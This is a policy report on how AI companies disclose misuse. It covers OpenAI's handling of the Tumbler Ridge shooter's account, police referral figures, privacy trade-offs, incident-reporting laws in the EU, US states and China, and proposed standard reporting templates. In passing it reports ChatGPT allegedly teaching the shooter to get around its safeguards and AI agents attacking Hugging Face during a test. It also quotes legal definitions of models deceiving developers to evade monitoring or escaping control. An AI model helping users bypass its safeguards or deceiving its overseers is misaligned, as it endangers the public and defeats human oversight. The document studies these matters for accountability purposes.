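Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI's software detected the account in June 2025 and staff reviewed it. They banned the user but did not contact the police, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" they required to do so. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed, and passed it to the police.

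The letter shows that a company can publish the basic facts of a case even when it may face lawsuits. But OpenAI wrote it only after the government had summoned its staff to Ottawa.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago" to revise its criteria. The new criteria allowed reviewers to refer a user who hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria. Global News asked when the changes took effect, but OpenAI didn't say. O'Leary's wording suggests that the revision began before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to users it had already banned.

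Solomon later said OpenAI would do this and report any qualifying cases to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm his statement, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

The published standard hardly changed. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes the standard that OpenAI applied to the shooter's account as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still described it as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Under almost the same wording, OpenAI would now make the opposite decision to the one it made in June 2025. Readers therefore need examples of how reviewers apply the standard as well as the standard itself.

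Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, because that also depended on how the police responded. Several victims and their families have sued OpenAI. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported in September that British Columbia was suing the company in California for failing to warn the police. Five weeks later, however, a news agency reported only that the province was pursuing legal options.

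### What OpenAI reports about referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. More referrals could mean more violent users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

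OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported the case to the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag. These dates imply an arrest around 20 June, so this referral was probably not one of the 200.

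The man denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, a court can't tell whether the model encouraged him, tried to calm him down or treated the conversation as fiction. The replies would also help an outsider judge OpenAI.

OpenAI publishes better figures on requests that governments send to it. Its policy is to release user data only in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI reported these totals for July to December 2025:

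| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Data other than the content of conversations | 224 | 146 |
| Content | 75 | 62 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 requests for the next six months, up from 309. It also lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, over the same period. A similar table could cover police referrals about violence, with one row for each outcome.

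OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Each report is meant to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures.

Anthropic has disclosed less about its standard for reporting conversations to the police, according to the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Brinsa writes that the company reported two Claude conversations within six weeks but has published no threshold for doing so.

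### The privacy objection

Misuse reports and police referrals both depend on companies monitoring what people write. At OpenAI, software scans users' content and behaviour for possible violations. When it flags something, trained staff may read the conversation and its context, and look for patterns over time. OpenAI limits what these reviewers can see and requires them to keep it confidential. These rules reduce the chance of a leak, but a stranger may still read something the user thought was private.

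Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues that making companies report more of these conversations would encourage surveillance and expose innocent people to police investigations. He also expects the reporting duty to spread, since technology companies carry almost everything people write, including emails and stored documents. He thinks the public should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

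Reporting more users can also mean reporting more people who aren't planning an attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of the planners and one in 10,000 of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Under a strict standard, staff report 80% of the flagged planners (72 people) and 1% of the other flagged users (about 100). Under a looser standard, they report 90% of the flagged planners (81) and 5% of the others (about 500).

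| | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported | 72 | 81 |
| Planners missed | 28 | 19 |
| Other people reported | 100 | 500 |

The looser standard catches nine more planners and sends the police to 400 more people who weren't planning anything. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how the police respond. A quiet visit from a trained officer is very different from an armed raid or 54 days in custody.

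Better review could improve both results, but staff would probably have to read more of each person's conversations. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, describes reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged chats and decide whether the police should know. This would take some of the decision away from the company, but it would also show private conversations to more people.

Geist and the politicians who criticised OpenAI disagree about how much companies should report, but some of their demands are compatible. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Geist wants companies to publish their standards and annual totals, and would accept uniform rules if those standards proved too strict. Companies can publish the standards and totals without revealing any conversation.

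### Can confidential disclosure hold a company to account?

An organization that receives confidential information from a company can hold that company to account on the public's behalf if it can check the company's claims, is free to contradict them and publishes its conclusions. METR did most of this when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. It read private transcripts, corrected OpenAI's explanation and disclosed the restrictions it had worked under.

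The Frontier Model Forum publishes research and guidance, but its members share the details of particular threats through a private exchange. The exchange may well make their models safer, but nobody outside can tell which company had a problem or how quickly it responded. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a hearing in June that the world would need trusted channels to carry information from the industry to the public and policymakers.

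In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI told the police about both accounts, but this did little to inform the public about ChatGPT's behaviour. In September, an American journalist revealed what was in some of the conversations and found that the chatbot had taught the shooter to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. The police were investigating a crime and had no particular reason to publish an assessment of the chatbot.

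The Canadian AI Safety Institute was in a better position to assess OpenAI's conduct. By April, it had access to all of the company's "protocols" and was working on a report, Solomon said in meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), promising that "we will get accountability". Written protocols show how a company intends to handle dangerous users, but the institute would also need to see real decisions to find out whether staff follow them.

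In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner requested OpenAI's policies and records of the shooter's interactions with its products. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order. More than eight months after the first request, the office was still trying to obtain some of the documents.

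A regulator or auditor who did get such records could publish a useful result without exposing anyone. If an auditor read 300 randomly chosen conversations that a company had flagged but not referred, and found none that met the company's threshold for referral, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the company had wrongly held back fewer than about 1% of them. That would be good evidence that staff were following the rules. But if there were 10,000 such conversations, the company could still have wrongly held back nearly 100, and any of those could involve someone who later carries out an attack.

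## What the law requires developers to report

By December 2026, the European Union, China and California had laws in force that require AI developers to report some risks or harms, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires companies to publish their misuse cases. The European and American laws require documents about the risks of each new model and reports to officials after a serious incident. Most of the misuse cases that companies report voluntarily fall outside the legal definitions of such an incident, often far outside.

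### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, so a company can show in another way that it complies, but it can't opt out of the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls a year later.

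The Code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

The three American state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and call a company that crosses it a "frontier developer". Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January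 2027, except for Illinois's rules on frameworks and audits, which start in 2028.

China's rule is much broader. Article 14 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, covers any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, with no threshold for computing power or revenue.

### What the EU's regulator receives

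A company that follows the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company submits an interim version. The company may redact only what national security law requires.

In the Model Report, the company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It also has to include all the relevant test results, explain how it scored them, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. A report like this on GPT-6 Astra would let an official see how OpenAI counted refusals on the tacit-knowledge test and read a few of the answers.

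Companies that follow the Code must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but the Code still requires companies that follow it to assess harmful manipulation for models on the European market.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for each Model Report to compare the risk "both with and without" safeguards, and suggested a target of doing this for 100% of the risks a company identified. The final Code drops the target and instead requires a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk "with the model fully elicited".

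In practice, the draft and final wording of the Code may require much the same testing. Under the final Code, testers must at least match the methods that the relevant attackers could use, which can include further training. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to deal with refusals that lower the scores. But the Code mentions a helpful-only model only "if it exists", so a company doesn't clearly have to make one. It could argue that the attackers it worries about couldn't remove the refusals from a closed model, and then test a version that still refuses some requests. The draft's wording would have left less room for that argument. The final wording has the advantage of tying the comparison to good elicitation, since a company can switch off every safeguard and still test the model badly.

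The public may not learn what a model can do without its safeguards, although European officials should. Companies must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The summary must include a high-level description of the results and safeguards, which could easily omit the comparison.

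Companies write the Model Report for officials, and it does not have to match the report they used internally when deciding on a release. The first draft would have required the two to match, but some respondents objected that legal departments might then insist on approving research into risks before staff could do it. The drafters dropped the requirement and asked for the company's reasoning instead.

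The Code is stronger on outside testing. Once a model is on the market, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Companies normally can't delay the publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. By contrast, OpenAI's pre-release testers have needed the company's approval to publish.

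### What the American states make public

California's law makes more information public than the EU's does, but requires less detail. *California SB 53* (2025), included in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires a large frontier developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. The company must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and can publish all this in a system card. If it removes anything to protect trade secrets or security, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

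None of the three state laws requires developers to report results from testing models without safeguards. Each requires a framework that describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it then applies safeguards. A company could test only the version with safeguards and still publish everything these laws require, although the order of those steps suggests testing the model's capabilities before applying safeguards.

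The laws can still make such tests compulsory indirectly, because a large developer has to follow its own published framework. OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests. If OpenAI skipped them, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that never promised the tests would not face that risk, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. A company can also change a promise it has made, but it must publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

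SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York and Illinois have the same rule. It could apply to a voluntary misuse report, for example if a company claimed that its safeguards had stopped a biological attack when it knew they had failed. The rule doesn't cover claims about ordinary fraud or propaganda.

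Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further in two ways. It requires machine-readable summaries, which would make it easier to collect and check several companies' results. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as a first. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result.

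The auditor sees the unredacted documents and judges whether the company has complied with the rules on frameworks, risk summaries and related disclosures. An auditor could therefore find out whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework. But the required audit doesn't cover the law's separate section on incident reports, so it may not reveal whether the company reported every incident it should have. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

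No federal law fills these gaps. President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that companies' cooperation with it is voluntary.

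### What counts as a serious incident

The EU's definition is fairly broad. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets these deadlines for a first report:

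- **Two days** for disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for the other kinds of harm.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report covers the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then update the authorities at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report analyzes the root cause and any safeguards that failed.

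Companies might hesitate to put all this in writing, so the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The act legal guide *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which reporting doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that it isn't yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

California uses the term "critical safety incident", which has four kinds:

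1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

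The fourth kind could arguably include the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. But the third and fourth kinds concern a model's own conduct, and the first requires tampering with the weights, so usually only the second is relevant when someone misuses a model through an ordinary account.

A *catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight". Risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere don't count.

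The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law use the same four kinds of incident and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The main differences are in the deadlines and the recipients. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. The 72 hours can also start as soon as a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company can't wait for its own investigation to finish.

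| Rule | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | No regular summary |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised annual summary, from January 2027 |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised annual summary, from January 2028 |
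| Illinois | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | Anonymised annual summary, by January 2029 |
| China | The relevant authorities | None in Article 14 | Nothing under Article 14 |

In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the company must tell an authority that can act on it, such as the police. The incident reports are exempt from the states' public records laws.

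The duties in China's Article 14 depend on whether something is illegal, not on how much harm it does. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. If a user breaks the law with the service, the company must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report that too. This comes closer than the Western laws to a general duty to report misuse. But Chinese law also forbids a great deal of political speech, so companies could have to report dissidents as well as criminals.

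### Two cases under each law

To show how differently these rules work, the table applies each one to two campaigns that companies have already made public, as if the rule had been in force and had covered the developer. One is "Tech and Tariffs", the Chinese influence operation whose cartoons and comments attracted almost no attention. The other is the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, which caused no reported deaths.

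| Rule | Low-impact influence operation | Serious intrusion without deaths |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No incident report | Report, probably within five days |
| California | No report | Probably no report |
| New York | No report | Probably no report |
| Illinois | No report | Probably no report |
| China | Report if the activity is illegal | Report if the activity is illegal |

The influence operation is the easier case. Nobody died or lost property, and there was no sign that the posts had violated anyone's rights. In Europe, the company would still have to consider such operations when assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. The case might therefore affect a Model Report without leading to an incident report.

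The intrusion would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach in Europe. The AI Office would then receive a first account within days, whereas the public waited two months for Anthropic's account. Later reports would also have to describe what inputs the attackers used and how they got past the safeguards. This is some of the evidence that outside critics wanted, but it would go to officials instead of to them.

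The European answer is open to some dispute. The Code doesn't define how serious a breach has to be, and Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. A company that doesn't follow the Code could point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. If the attackers stole personal data, the company would probably still have to report the intrusion, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right.

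The intrusion falls short of the state laws' reporting requirements in two ways. Anthropic reported no damage close to $1 billion, and people approved the most important steps. Even if a criminal gang used a model to cause $2 billion in damage, the developer would have no clear duty to report the attack in any of the three states if a gang member directed every stage, because the model would have acted with meaningful human oversight.

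A regulator could dispute how much oversight is "meaningful". In one part of the 2025 campaign, the operator spent only minutes reviewing hours of work by Claude. Approving a break-in after a quick look might not count as meaningful oversight. If it doesn't, Anthropic's contested figure of 80 to 90% autonomy would matter legally as well as technically. This campaign would still fall below the damage threshold.

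A Chinese developer would have difficulty deciding what is illegal. Hacking and spreading false information can both be crimes in China, but OpenAI and Anthropic attributed these two campaigns to people who probably served the Chinese state's interests. A company that discovered such users might not regard them as criminals, or the authority it should notify might already know about them.

### Published cases that would trigger no report

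The American laws also wouldn't require developers to report many other published cases, including some of the most alarming ones. Nothing suggests that the dating-app studio took more than $1 billion from its victims. The phone surveillance system in Mali could lead to serious abuses, but surveillance isn't one of the harms covered by the state laws.

The definition would not cover the northern Yemen group's use of Claude for rocket guidance software, even if the rockets worked. The laws cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the rockets were conventional. If one of them killed 60 people, the developer would probably still not have to report it, because people chose to build and fire the rocket.

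The laws cover biology, but only once harm occurs. Anthropic blocked the request for help making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, so it was not a critical safety incident. Under the EU Code it was at most a *near miss*, a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A company may have to update its Model Report after a near miss, and the report of a serious incident should include data on any near misses connected to it. The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself.

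The 24-hour rule would not have applied when OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, even if the shooter had lived in California. The rule covers only critical safety incidents, and a person planning a shooting is not one. The shooting itself, which killed eight people and involved no weapon of the kinds the law lists, would not have qualified either. In the EU, a developer would have to report a similar shooting within ten days if its model had contributed to the deaths, but this duty would begin only after someone had died.

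EU law would probably require the developer to report the case of the hacktivist who attacked European political parties. The break-ins were a serious breach, and the search engine for stolen personal data probably also violated data protection law. The state laws would not require a report.

The thresholds are high partly because California's legislators wanted to alert officials to serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. If developers had to report every scam, a state emergency office would receive many cases better suited to the police, along with a lot of information about ordinary users. But the government will probably already know about a disaster that has killed 50 people by the time a developer reports it, so the report may be more useful for explaining what the model did.

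New York's new office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency, without the state passing another law. The act gives information gathered after a critical safety incident as one example.

### The White House accord

The newest federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external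 auditor* (2026).

The accord sets deadlines for hiring auditors and for setting standards, but not for publishing results. Companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, though the auditors could begin by checking a company against its own safety framework. These audits would start a year earlier than in Illinois, but without the force of the Illinois law, which sets rules for auditors' independence and requires companies to publish a version of the findings.

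Companies decide whether to join the accord and whether to keep its promises. A company that missed the December deadline would not be breaking a law, but it would break a commitment to the president, which could harm the company in other ways. If it falsely claimed to have met the deadline, it might violate the state rules against misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Enforcement so far

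Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have penalised a company for failing to report an incident. According to reports, California's lawsuit against OpenAI mainly alleges inadequate safeguards, not a failure to file a report. New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until 2027.

The maximum penalties vary widely. California's is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just large enough to count as a large frontier developer. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, as does Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins. In California and New York, these penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but don't face these fines if they fail to. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

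As of early December 2026, no state had published a summary of incidents. California's emergency office must start producing them on 1 January 2027, using anonymised and combined information about the reports it has reviewed. The first summary could contain very few incidents or none, because there are so few frontier developers and the threshold is so high. The hacking campaigns, frauds and weapons projects that companies disclosed in 2026 might all fall below that threshold.

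## Reporting rules that would make companies comparable

Readers can't tell from what AI companies publish today which company has the most misuse, or whose model would be most dangerous without safeguards. The companies use different terms, tests, timetables and measures of severity. Several organisations have proposed common rules, and their proposals contain most of what a short standard form would need, but none of these organisations asks companies for the main figures on both misuse and risk.

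### What blocks comparison

Companies describe their test models in different ways. Anthropic has used "low-refusal" versions, Meta has tested models "without guardrails", and OpenAI gave SecureBio a "railfree" one. Bowen and colleagues want every company to use the same definition of a pre-mitigation model. At a minimum, the model should comply with any request it can carry out. Reporting a measured refusal rate would be clearer still, because a "low-refusal" model might refuse 2% of dangerous questions or 30%, and readers need the rate to account for those refusals.

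Companies can also run the same test differently. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it used a version in which the model picks one right answer from a list. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so readers would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick out every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have been saturated.

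Google and Anthropic also used versions of this test that spring. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals.

Misuse reports usually leave out how many accounts the company examined, so readers can't separate the amount of misuse from the effort that went into finding it. The reports also come out irregularly. Anthropic published three in 2025 but only one in the first eleven months of 2026. Regular reporting is possible, since Meta publishes quarterly reports on abuse of its social platforms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found no such reports on Meta's AI models.

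Companies also lack a common scale of severity. They use the Breakout Scale for propaganda, while Anthropic scores hackers from 0 to 100 and rates some weapons projects by how close the technology is to working. None of these scales can show whether the dating-app fraud was worse than a break-in at a bank.

Safeguards are just as hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

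### A standard form for single incidents

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has designed a form for reporting AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the four systems, and the other 19 filled gaps.

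Only seven questions are compulsory:

- the title
- a description
- how the AI system was involved
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

Severity has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the scale can include blocked attempts, such as the chikungunya request. The American reporting laws leave such attempts out. The scale also works for any kind of misuse, though its levels are broad.

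The form has other shortcomings for reporting misuse. The name and version of the AI system are optional. One answer to the question about the system's involvement combines "overreliance and intentional misuse", so a patient who trusted a chatbot too much could be put in the same category as a fraudster. A separate question about wrongful use could distinguish them, but it is also optional.

The form also describes one event at a time, so a company could complete it perfectly for a hundred cases without revealing how many it had found in total.

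In March 2026 ETSI, a European standards body, turned the OECD's questions into a machine-readable record. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) gives each question its own data field, so a researcher could combine records from several companies automatically. But most of the fields are optional, and a researcher can't compare companies on a question that some of them left blank.

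An alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations wants its members to share information about security incidents involving AI within fixed periods, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The alliance is mainly concerned with AI agents that go out of control, but the same kind of deadline could apply to misuse reports.

### What open-ended questions produce

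The G7 countries have already tried a common reporting system. Under their Hiroshima framework, launched in February 2025 and run by the OECD, organisations answer 39 questions, most of them open-ended, about how they manage AI risks. One question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is how the organisation deals with incidents and misuse after it releases a system. A company could answer this in detail without giving any numbers.

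The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the 24 available by late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Many reports described safety tests, but few gave results. Most also did not distinguish measures already in use from those only planned.

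Large AI developers sometimes gave less detail than smaller organisations. Some answered with links to their own policies and system cards. A company can edit a linked page after submitting its report, which makes it hard to follow changes over time.

OECD staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but nobody checks whether the answers are true.

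In the first round, companies answered the same questions but still couldn't be compared, because they could choose what each question covered and how precisely to answer it. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding structured questions, numbers and examples of good answers. They also want organisations to show which parts of a report an outsider has audited.

The OECD released a second version in May 2026, with different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use other companies' systems. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the OECD (2026). Mistral also promised to, even though it had published no safety framework. The OECD's announcement doesn't mention any required figures on misuse or dangerous abilities.

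### A checklist for dangerous-ability tests

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers only how to report benchmark tests in chemistry and biology. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Under its 28 criteria, a company should explain what danger a test relates to, how it marked the answers, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on and how it tried to bring out the model's best performance. It should also give the uncertainty in the results, compare them with human scores and explain what it concluded.

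A company can get credit without publishing dangerous details. It can show them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the model's report.

Reed and colleagues tried the checklist on three reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two people scored each criterion separately and then settled their disagreements with the third author. They also let the companies comment. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 could apply to any one test.

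OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 scored at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 5 of 19.

The companies had different strengths, and 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one of them, so each could improve a lot by copying the others. All three reports lacked an example question, a full description of elicitation and a clear statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

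Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered the harder version of the virology test.

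These scores are from before the companies had seen the checklist, so they are a poor guide to the system cards of late 2026. They also measure how well a company describes its tests, not how good the tests are.

### Scores, thresholds and resistance to attack

Under STREAM, a company states which safeguards were on during a test. Bowen and colleagues also want companies to report results with and without safeguards, and evidence of how easily an attacker could bypass those safeguards. This evidence would cover jailbreaks, fine-tuning services and, for open models, changes to the weights.

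Bowen and colleagues propose that public reports state, at minimum, whether a model crossed a capability threshold, but this isn't enough to compare companies. Suppose two companies give their models the same test, and both models score 65%. If one company's threshold is 50% and the other's is 80%, the first will report that its model is dangerous and the second that its model is safe. In a shorter version of their proposal, Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies consider publishing the scores as well, but a common standard would have to require this.

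### A shared vocabulary for hacking

Security researchers already have common names for hackers' methods in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. If two AI companies report "lateral movement", readers know the companies mean the same thing. Companies also need to state which version they used, because MITRE updates the catalogue. Guru and colleagues used version 18 for their study of 832 banned Claude accounts.

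Names for methods don't measure danger, though. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly (0.27) with Anthropic's risk score and explained about 7% of the variation. The kind of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to fill the gap in ATT&CK for attacks that AI agents run by themselves. Until the catalogue changes, companies that use it should report separately how much of each attack a person directed.

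### A template for misuse reports

The template below combines these proposals with companies' existing practices, and no organisation has adopted it. The second column gives the source of each field, or "New" for the one field that appears in none of the sources. The last column fills in the template from Guru and colleagues' study, which is more systematic than most misuse reports.

| Field | Origin | Anthropic's study of banned accounts |
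|---|---|---|
| Period | Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Services covered | Guru and colleagues | Claude's chat service, Claude Code and access through other software |
| Accounts reviewed by staff | New | **Empty** |
| Accounts banned | Anthropic's public statistics | **Empty** for the full total; 832 in the sample |
| Selection rule | Guru and colleagues | Accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK |
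| Model version | OECD form, where it is optional | **Empty** |
| Severity | OECD form | A 0–100 risk score, but no level on a common scale |
| Uplift | Guru and colleagues | Part of the risk score, with no separate result |
| Confidence | Anthropic's misuse reports | **Empty** |
| Action taken | OECD form, where it is optional | Bans, better detection and sharing information with partners |

The most important missing figure is the total number of accounts Anthropic banned for hacking that year, because the 832 accounts could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans for breaking its usage policy, but that policy covers much more than hacking, so readers can't use that number as the total. Reporting the model version would also help readers judge Anthropic's claim that hackers haven't misused its strongest models.

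OpenAI's statement that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 would fill in even less of the form, because it gives a period and an action but not the number of accounts. A company could still describe networks in its case studies if it also gave the number of accounts in each.

Each report should include totals for all the misuse the company found, along with detailed cases, which can remain a selection. Using the OECD's five levels would make the cases roughly comparable, and specialised measures such as the Breakout Scale could add detail.

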